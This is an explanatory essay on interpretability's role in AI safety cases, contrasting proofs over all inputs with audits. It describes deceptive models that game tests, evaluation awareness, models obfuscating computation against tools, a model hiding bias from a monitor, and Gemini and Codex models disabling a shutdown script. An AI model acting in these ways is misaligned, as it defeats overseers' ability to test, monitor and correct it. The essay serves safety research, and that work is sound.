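# Guarantees or audits: what interpretability should contribute to AI safety cases

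## What a safety case claims, and three kinds of claim about a model

Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks, the learned programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a safety case, the developer or operator of a system sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government researchers have tried to adapt them to the most capable AI models.

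Safety cases are an awkward fit for neural networks. An aircraft maker can explain why each part is there and what it does. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the developers of a neural network design only the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms the network learns. Interpretability could supply some of that understanding, but researchers disagree about what kind of claim it should support.

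### Claim, argument, evidence, setting

The usual definition of a safety case comes from a glossary entry in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, which requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

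The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives an example in which the top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. That claim is split into two others, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. The second rests partly on the claim that the aircrew are competent. The argument for their competence is that they have trained for the task, fly often enough to stay in practice, and pass periodic assessments. The evidence includes course reports, flying logbooks and proof that supervisors check those logbooks every month. The logbooks alone would prove little without an explanation of why they bear on the claim. The manual also calls it unrealistic to argue that an aircraft is safe for every kind of use in every environment.

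In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. In the United States, manufacturers follow guidance from the federal aviation regulator, the FAA. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, and no single fault may cause it. Manufacturers show this by analysis, and add ground, flight or simulator tests where the analysis needs them. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and it relies partly on a disciplined development process in which engineers write down every requirement and check the design against it.

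In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this practice with the AI version. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights ended without a crash. They object that safety cases for AI mostly start from a finished model and argue from the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it. Even so, they report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks. In 2024, Anthropic also published a sketch of a safety case that draws on interpretability.

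Buhl and colleagues outline what a safety case might contain. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do so even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who attacked the model. The scope allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and tools around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this outline would be sufficient for any real system. Once models become capable of causing such an event, the developer can no longer argue from inability and has to argue about what the model will do, which is when its internals begin to matter.

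### The inside of a network

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. The *weights* are numbers that determine what each layer does. They are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers that the layers compute on a particular input, so a researcher who records them learns how the model processes the inputs she ran.

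A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a line of code containing a bug. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things and that features do not each have their own neuron.

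The common explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can fit only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these as long as few features are active at once, though the features overlap slightly and interfere with each other.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out part of the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) with a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised the method only after they had reverse-engineered the network.

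Four tools come up repeatedly in work on larger models:

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where a is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the strengths f are zero on any one input. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the *reconstruction error*.
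- A *transcoder* stands in for a piece of the model's computation. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately, and the transcoder learns to imitate that block's output from its input with a wider set of parts, few of them active at a time. Researchers can then trace which features feed into which.
- A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples, such as true and false statements. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. The model may still make no use of it.
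- *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it, and watching how the output changes. It tests cause and effect where a probe finds only correlation.

### Three claims

M(x) is the model's output on input x, and h(M(x)) is 1 if that output is harmful and 0 if it is not. A language model's output is partly random, so x includes the random numbers used to generate it.

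An *all-input claim* is a statement about every member of a set X of inputs:

h(M(x)) = 0 for every x in X.

The claim is that the model's output is harmless on every input in X. If X is small, a developer can test every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes this as feasible for software when the relevant inputs number in the millions, and reports a test rig that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, or about 28 million a day. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of exactly ten pieces, far too many to test, so the evidence would have to be a proof, or something close to one, based on the weights and covering all of X. It would also need a precise definition of harm, which is hard to write for anything as open-ended as advice or computer code.

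A *distributional claim* is about inputs drawn from a probability distribution D, such as the requests that customers will send next month:

P(h(M(x)) = 1) ≤ e, for x drawn from D.

A safety case might claim that the probability of a harmful output is at most e. Safety engineers outside AI routinely make such claims. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* cites the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose software was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The evidence for such a claim comes from a large sample of tests, with a reliable way to judge each result. Littlewood and Wright describe the standard method, operational testing, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as real use.

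An all-input claim over X implies a distributional claim with e = 0 for any D that stays inside X. The converse does not hold, because a model could fail every time it sees a particular phrase and still satisfy a distributional claim with e = one in a million, if the phrase is rare enough under D. That bound would not apply to an attacker who searches for the phrase, since the attacker's inputs are not drawn from D.

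The remaining claim concerns an *audit*, an investigation meant to find hidden problems in a model:

P(the audit finds the flaw | M has a hidden flaw) ≥ p.

One kind of claim is that if the model has a hidden flaw, the audit will find it with probability at least p. To estimate p, researchers test the audit on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to have known flaws. The samples tend to be small. If an audit team catches all 20 flawed models in a sample of 20, it has shown with 95% confidence only that p is at least 86%, and only for flaws like the ones in the sample. The team must also test models without flaws, because an audit that flags every model would have a p of 100%.

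Even with a well-measured p, we can't calculate how likely a model that passes is to be safe unless we also know how common hidden flaws are. Suppose 100 models in every 1,000 have a hidden flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. With p = 0.9, the audit misses 10 of the flawed models, which pass along with the 900 sound ones, so about 1.1% of the models that pass are flawed. With p = 0.5, about 5.3% are. The rate of 100 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the rate for real models.

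### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives a simple statistical model for working out how unreliable the system could still be. Software does not wear out. It is right or wrong on each input, and chance enters through which inputs it receives. If each input has the same probability q of causing a failure, and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ.

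The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, and therefore

q ≈ 3/n.

A million clean tests thus put the failure rate below about three in a million, which still allows for 3,000 failures over a billion uses. The true number may well be zero, but the developer cannot tell from these tests. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

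Butler and Finelli applied this to flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed, and testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that testing cannot establish reliability at that level. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait ten hours for each test to finish. Three billion short tests would be expensive but conceivable, although something would have to judge three billion answers.

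The formula's assumptions are harder to satisfy than the number of tests it requires. The tests must be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one prompt do not count as a thousand tests. They must also resemble real use, or the bound will not apply to it. Real use shifts as users change their habits and other companies build the model into products its developer did not anticipate.

A model that can recognise a test breaks this condition, and careful sampling cannot fully fix the problem. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness* and have measured it in recent models. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, which the developer generally does not know. It behaves well on all of those, but fails at rate q on the remaining tests and in real use. Only (1 − r)n of the tests then provide information about q, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If the model recognises 99%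 of a million tests, a clean record provides only as much evidence as 10,000 tests, and is consistent with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If it recognises all of them, the record places no limit on the failure rate in real use.

### The disagreement

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it. Some researchers want interpretability to pursue the more demanding part of this definition and help establish claims about a model's behaviour on all inputs. Others think it should aim to make audits more likely to find whatever is wrong. They disagree about whether anyone can establish all-input claims for a trained network, whether a safety case needs them, and how much money and talent should still go into trying.

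## The case for aiming at claims that hold for every input

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the first researchers to try to reverse-engineer neural networks systematically. In an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he writes that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning researchers usually measure expected values, which are averages over a distribution of inputs, while Olah worries about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in the distribution.

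Olah allows that the claim may only need to cover "deliberate" failures, in which case a model that gets a date wrong by mistake would not count against it. But he says it is very unclear how to define "deliberate" formally. He calls his route to such claims a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working, and describes it as a north star for his team's research. He thinks researchers should aim at all-input claims, but does not suggest that anyone can make them yet.

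### Listing parts instead of inputs

No developer can run every possible prompt, so Olah proposes going through the parts of the model instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Olah co-wrote, argues that a complete list of features would provide a "universal quantifier" (the logician's term for "for every") over the basic units of the network's computation. Researchers could then begin to show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist anywhere in the model and so cannot run on any input.

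In the notation of the three claims above, let B be the class of circuits that can produce some harm h. The all-input claim follows from two statements:

- If h(M(x)) = 1 for some input x, then a circuit in B produced that output.
- M contains no circuit in B.

Only the statement about how the harm arises involves inputs. The other statement is about the network's fixed structure. A researcher who had established both would not need to run the model.

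The list of features would also be far smaller than the activation space it replaces. Dividing each of 1,000 activation dimensions into "high" and "low" gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰¹. If the activations break down into features that people can understand one at a time, the researcher has millions or billions of items to examine, few enough for a computer to get through. Elhage and colleagues see a further benefit in catching "unknown unknowns". Someone working through a complete list will come across features that nobody thought to test for.

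The obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in tiny networks trained on synthetic data, so that they knew the true features in advance. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. It represented only the two most important features when features were common, but more than two, with some interference between them, when features were rare. Superposition prevents a researcher from finding features one at a time by subtracting each one's direction from the activations before looking for the next, because each subtraction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with that direction.

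Elhage and colleagues describe three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, recover the features after training (as sparse autoencoders do), or combine the two. In their toy networks, penalizing large activations removed superposition but made performance somewhat worse. They expect a large drop in performance in real language models, which probably benefit a great deal from packing many rare features together.

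### Four premises

Neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues write the argument out formally. It seems to need these premises:

1. Features and the connections between them account for everything the network computes, on every input.
2. Researchers can find all the features.
3. Researchers can recognise harmful behaviour from the features and circuits that produce it.
4. Researchers can check the ways in which features combine.

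If all four hold and the search turns up nothing harmful, the model does not behave harmfully on any input.

Researchers are a long way from finding all of a model's features. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% at most. A distributional claim might still hold if some rare features are missing from the list, but an all-input claim might not, because one of the missing features could be the one that matters. The list also depends on a distribution of inputs, which the argument was meant to avoid. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded while the model processed a sample of text, so the autoencoder can't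 learn a feature that stayed inactive throughout that sample. Some researchers hope to avoid this dependence by working with the weights, which are the same for every input.

Recognising harm takes more than searching the list for a feature labelled "deception". Elhage and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model which represents the world will represent unsavoury behaviour too. For example, a model needs some notion of deception to summarise a spy novel. They suggest claiming instead that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. These could include the circuits that determine what the model tells a user about its own work. A list of features would not be enough to establish such a claim, because it is about connections.

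A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs that could be connected. A computer checking a million pairs per second would need about 16,000 years to check them all, without looking at any combination of three. Most pairs probably have little to do with each other, and Olah hopes that the rest are well organised. He notes that some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y" (a token is a word-piece), which a researcher could treat as one family with two variables instead of thousands of separate items. He also considers having AI systems do the auditing, but worries about whether people could trust them.

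The argument depends most on the premise that features account for everything the network computes. More computing power and better methods could help with finding features and checking their combinations. But if some of the computation happens outside the features, researchers could list every feature, label each one correctly, check every combination and still miss the harm. The premise also extends the conclusion to inputs that nobody has run. Elhage and colleagues recognise that they need this extension. They reject understanding a model separately on narrow sets of inputs, because useful statements about safety require accounts of its mechanisms that also hold outside the usual distribution.

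### Deception and worst-case transparency

A very low measured failure rate is good enough for a nuclear reactor's protection software, but *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, gives the main reason it isn't good enough for AI models. He is concerned about models that look well behaved because they understand how developers train them and are playing along. Many models can lie when asked to, which he does not count as deception in this sense.

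The 3/n bound on a clean test record doesn't apply to a model that fakes good behavior whenever it thinks it is being tested. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has used the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a particular number hundreds of digits long. The model could recognise the factors easily by multiplying them, but nobody today can compute them, so no tester could write that prompt. The model would pass every test until someone with a better computer or a new algorithm published the factors. A researcher who understood the whole network could in principle find the circuit that does the multiplication and comparison without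 knowing the factors.

Hubinger calls this ability *worst-case transparency* and defines it as being able to answer questions that cover every component, such as "Does X exist anywhere in the model?" For a best-case question, such as "What does this component do?", the researcher can choose a component she understands. Hubinger argues that alignment needs worst-case transparency. A researcher who has explained 95% of a model's components knows that those components are safe, but deception could be in the other 5%, or in how the components she understands interact.

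The *auditing game* is a way to practise. Olah's former team at OpenAI played a version with image classifiers. One researcher would secretly alter a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to use interpretability tools to work out what had changed, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Hubinger proposed a three-player version for language models. An attacker plants a flaw, perhaps by fine-tuning the model on wrong facts about capital cities. An auditor receives the altered model, but not the original or the training data, and has to describe the flaw. A judge scores how well the description matches what the attacker did. The rules might imitate triggers that nobody can reproduce by letting the auditor test the model only on Reddit text when the flaw appears only on text from elsewhere.

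In an auditing game, the attacker will try to put the flaw where the auditor's tools are weakest, so the auditor can't do well by explaining only the easy parts of the network. But a good record in the game supports only an audit claim, and only against attackers of a certain skill. Hubinger values the game because it pushes researchers to develop tools for worst-case questions, but they would still need a separate argument that those tools cover the whole model.

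Hubinger acknowledges that this would be hard, and he places tools that work on deceptive models at the top two of the eight levels in his tech tree. A deceptive model could defeat some tools by not thinking about deception very often. It could also decide to behave well until something very strange happens, and reconsider everything then. Neither strategy requires the model to know how its own weights encode its thoughts. A developer also can't use tools that work only on non-deceptive models to find out whether her model is deceptive.

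Hubinger's preferred solution is *precursor checking*, ruling out something simpler that deception requires. For instance, a model that can't plan far ahead may have no reason to behave well now to gain something later. Developers could check for long-range planning throughout training and stop it from developing. This approach fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor. Hubinger suggests one way this could happen, where a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and end up acting much like a long-range planner.

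### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's goal for Anthropic is considerably weaker than Olah's, though the two can sound alike. Amodei wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares this to a medical scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A developer could examine a model, retrain it and examine it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it worked.

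This is an audit claim with a high value of p. The word "most" allows for kinds of problem that the scan never finds, and "a high probability" allows for some misses among the kinds it usually finds. A model that passed would be less likely to have a hidden flaw, but it could still have one. Amodei writes elsewhere in the essay that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which would be an all-input claim, but the 2027 target does not depend on it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that even reliable detection was too much to expect.

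The two goals require different research. A team that wants a high p can concentrate on the flaws it considers most likely and ignore a part of the network that never seems to matter. To make an all-input claim, it would have to account for that part too.

### Whether networks are made of features

The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that a network's whole computation consists of features, represented as directions, each with a meaning that a person could understand. The weak version holds only that many such features exist, and there is now a lot of evidence for that. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But finding millions of features like this does not show that the network contains nothing else.

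One reason for doubt is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't represent in any particular place. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. In a sense the program knows that one move is better than another, but that knowledge comes from the whole search, so a researcher couldn't find it in any single place. If a model's dishonesty worked the same way, a list of the model's representations would not include it.

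Other parts of a computation may be explicit and still hard to interpret. Many programs use a counter to track how often they have repeated a step. A counter inside a network might not correspond to anything in the text, so a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would see no pattern. She would have to understand the procedure before she could work out what the counter was for.

It is also unclear what would make a list complete. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A larger dictionary might instead have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would reproduce the activations well but hide how the network combines colour and shape. A dictionary with an entry for every example in the data could reproduce all the activations without explaining anything. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that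 the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. If this is right, a sparse autoencoder could have no reconstruction error and still produce the wrong list.

Defenders of the enumeration argument have two replies. The first is that developers could change the networks. If today's networks don't break down into a tidy list of features, perhaps others could, and Elhage and colleagues are willing to consider models designed to be free of superposition. This answers the objection only if developers are willing to use such models in place of stronger ones.

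The other reply is to search for mechanisms as well as features. The chess program may not record its reasons for a move, but it still contains the search procedure. Hubinger's worst-case questions include whether a model contains particular algorithms, such as optimisation (a procedure that looks for the option scoring best on some measure). A researcher who found no such procedure anywhere in a model could rule out everything that depends on one. This reply seems right, but it requires a complete account of the network's algorithms instead of a complete list of its features, and nobody has shown that the account is easier to get. Capable models may also need to search and plan for good reasons, in which case finding the procedure would not settle whether the model is dangerous.

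### Whether there is anything precise to prove

Nobody has the exact definition of "harmful", "deliberate" or "deceptive" that a proof would need. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that calling a system deceptive attributes beliefs and aims to it, while interpretability describes algorithms. Nobody knows in general how to translate one description into the other, so even a complete account of a model's algorithms might not settle whether the model is deceiving anyone.

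Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how hard the question can be in practice, using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, which is the kind of deception that worries safety researchers.

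Smith and colleagues then consider a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, and the monitor missed it. The model might have planned the concealment, like the poker player, or picked up a habit, like the dog. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

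Another of their examples separates this problem from the problem of incomplete lists. In it, a model is just an enormous table of stored answers, some of which are lies. A researcher could know everything about how the model works, since all it does is look up answers, but it would retrieve lies and true statements in the same way. Real language models are not lookup tables, but the example shows that someone could fully understand a mechanism without being able to recognise harm in it.

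Hubinger answers that researchers don't need to define a harmful property if they can recognise it when they see it. His worst-case transparency explicitly covers such properties. A person, or an AI system that people trust, would examine each mechanism and judge whether it was dangerous. These judgements could provide good evidence about the whole model, but not a proof, and the conclusion would be only as reliable as the judgements.

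Others would replace deception with something easier to define, such as lying, where a model states something it believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this helps somewhat, but they found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so an apparent lie might be an honest report of a new belief. A model can also mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests breaking strategic deception into the abilities it probably requires, including a representation of the user's beliefs, knowledge of the model's own situation, the pursuit of long-term goals, and reasoning that an overseer can't see. Each might have a recognisable mechanism, though the essay concedes that some may not. Hubinger's precursor checking follows the same logic, and needs only one of these abilities to be both necessary for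 deception and detectable.

These substitutes would give researchers something more definite to prove, such as that a certain feature never influences a certain circuit, or that a model never plans more than a few steps ahead. A developer would still have to argue, without a proof, that a model with this property cannot deceive anyone in the way that matters.

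## The case for auditing and detection, and Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, and possibly the only one. In a May 2025 post giving his personal views, he wrote that he no longer believed this. He did not expect any current line of research, whether on a model's internals or its behaviour, to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligence (a system far smarter than any person).

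Nanda agrees with Hubinger and Amodei that a deceptive model could pass tests of its behaviour. Some people would rely on interpretability instead, arguing that a model's internal processing is much harder to fake. Nanda objects that they don't hold interpretability to the same standard as behavioural tests.

He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. This is weaker than an all-input claim, which allows no failures, but it would still be very hard to demonstrate. If a single audit had to provide all of that assurance, researchers would need to run it on about 3,000 flawed models without missing one, according to the 3/n rule.

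Nanda is not very confident in this forecast. It could prove wrong if developers change how they train models, or if large numbers of AI systems do the research, since they might be able to inspect every feature in detail.

### Six obstacles

Nanda gives six reasons why interpretability will fall short of high reliability. Some of them count much more against claims about all inputs than against audits.

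Interpretability tools miss some features, and researchers sometimes misread the ones they do find. One missed feature can invalidate a claim about how a model behaves on all inputs, but an audit can still detect a flaw after missing several. Suppose a hidden flaw involves four features, and a tool has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find all four only 6% of the time, but it will find at least one 94% of the time, and one may be enough to make an auditor suspicious. In practice, the chances of finding each feature probably aren't independent, which would narrow the gap between those percentages.

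Researchers also lack a ground truth, an independent record of what the network is doing, to check their explanations against. Even if someone listed every feature, nobody could tell that the list was complete. Auditors, by contrast, can check their findings against the known flaws in model organisms, though flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find.

Nanda thinks that models have some clean, interpretable structure and a "long tail" of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. A claim about all inputs has to cover the tail. Auditors could mostly ignore the tail if dangerous abilities such as deception depend on the clean structure. Nanda guesses that they do, but says he can't be sure.

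Proving that something is absent from a model is also hard. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would need to understand to rule out a circuit for deception, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. Hubinger raised the same problem and concluded that researchers need tools that cover the whole model, while Nanda concludes that they shouldn't count on proving absence. This is a problem for claims about how a model behaves on all inputs, but not for an audit that finds positive evidence of a flaw.

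Nanda adds that failing to find misalignment tells us little. This is true only if p is low or unknown, as the earlier example of 1,000 models showed.

Researchers could try to avoid having to prove a negative by running only the part of the model they understand and discarding the rest, along with any deception circuit it contained. But an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations can carry information that isn't captured by its feature labels, for instance in the exact strengths of the features, so researchers might keep the circuit without realising it.

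Nanda considers scale the most solvable obstacle. When he wrote, most of the best results came from toy models or from language models that were already out of date. He expects that interpreting larger models will require a lot of help from AI systems, which will make mistakes. If an AI labelled a billion features with 99.9% accuracy, a million of the labels would be wrong, which is too many to support a claim about all inputs. An auditor could still use the labels to decide where to look and then check the suspicious features herself, though she would miss a dangerous feature that had been labelled harmless.

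Finally, a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't interpret it. This is the most serious of Nanda's obstacles for audits. If the model organisms used to estimate p don't obfuscate their computation this way, the estimate could be far too high for a model that does. Obfuscation could also make a proof about the weights harder to find, but a valid proof would still hold. The loss from giving up on proof is therefore greatest in the case that worries Hubinger, a model that is working against its overseers.

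### One layer among several

Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect defences. He borrows the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. An interpretability tool can be worth having even if it is less accurate than the other layers, as long as it catches flawed models that they miss. For example, if a behavioural test misses 20% of flawed models and an interpretability tool misses 50%, only 10% get past both when the misses are independent, but 20% still get through if the tool catches only models that the test would have caught anyway.

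The layers can also save money. A probe costs very little to run, so a developer could use one on every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor, such as a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning. This gives up some of the protection of two layers, because the expensive monitor never checks the conversations that the probe wrongly clears.

Other layers might include honeypots (situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving when it thinks it can get away with it) and asking many copies of a model the same questions without letting them coordinate their answers. Interpretability could improve some of these tests, or suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers then check by other means.

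Nanda repeated the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, recorded in July 2025. He said it would be incredibly helpful to find deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably", and that he wanted to make detection as reliable as possible. In his introduction, Wiblin says Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

One of Nanda's examples in the interview shows how easily researchers can overinterpret a striking result. A team led by David Bau edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked for directions to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome. The edit may have only added a new association strong enough to outweigh the old fact, rather than replacing it. Later work found that when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. A developer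 who thought she had deleted dangerous knowledge this way might only have suppressed it, which is much easier to undo.

### Giving up on full reverse engineering

The rest of the team followed in December 2025. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they announced that they had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. They now wanted to work directly on problems they thought mattered for making advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress with experiments.

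They gave several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach. Superposition can spread a feature over several layers. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the disabled component did. Models also increasingly work through long chains of sampled text, conversations and calls to outside tools, so researchers would have a much more complicated process to explain. Some researchers have made progress on networks designed to be interpretable, but the team saw no sign that these would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

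The team's claim was about where the next researcher could do the most good. The team did not say that ambitious reverse engineering was useless or should stop, and it said it couldn't rule out that more time and investment would make it work. It called reverse engineering one bet among several and argued that interpretability can be useful without it. It also wanted to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Defenders of ambitious work have more reason to object to this standard than to the team's other claims, since a map of a network might have little practical use until it is nearly finished. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, published a defence of the ambitious approach within days.

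### The sparse autoencoder results

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it hoped would translate any activation into terms people could understand. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but Google DeepMind's researchers later admitted that they hadn't known how to interpret them. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but they couldn't tell how much it helped to reduce an error that was still substantial.

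They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which could use the whole activation, with a classifier that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features. The team expected the restricted classifier to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks because it had less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. It did worse, while the linear probes were nearly perfect and took little compute.

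A broader comparison by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, had similar results (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They tested probes in conditions where they thought autoencoders should have an advantage, such as when training examples were scarce or wrongly labelled, but the autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the alternatives. Autoencoders also looked promising for detecting spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that they had really wanted autoencoders to win, but that early results repeatedly favoured autoencoders only until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

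Some of the evidence favoured autoencoders. Google DeepMind cites a study in which they seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, although they did worse when the data was only in English. Autoencoders have also helped researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows anything about a person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders are most useful to researchers who don't know what they are looking for, and that those who do should build a labelled dataset and train a probe. It cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought they didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

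A company can use probes to flag known kinds of misuse, but an auditor searching for a flaw that nobody has thought of has no labelled examples to train a probe on. The negative results therefore provide little evidence about whether autoencoders would help her.

They are also weak evidence about all-input claims, because a dictionary of features could be complete or have large gaps regardless of how it does in a classification contest. The reconstruction error is better evidence about completeness, and Google DeepMind reports no sign that it is going away. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained, which suggests that the error contains real features as well as interference between overlapping ones.

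### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team now typically starts a project with a *North Star*, a goal that would be an important step towards making advanced AI safe. Since it can't study future models directly, it looks for a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be an auditing game in which researchers look for a secret goal that others have trained into a model.

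The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince you that you had made progress towards the North Star. A lie detector that catches a model only when it thinks "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. Audits tested only on planted flaws have the same weakness.

Researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They move on to complicated methods only if these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda (2025) uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as the main example. In that work, simple steering beat more complex techniques.

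The team's own example came from an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nanda told Wiblin that this behaviour had worried him and that he had thought it might be real.

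The researchers began by reading the chain of thought. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without looking at its internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Google DeepMind notes that another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

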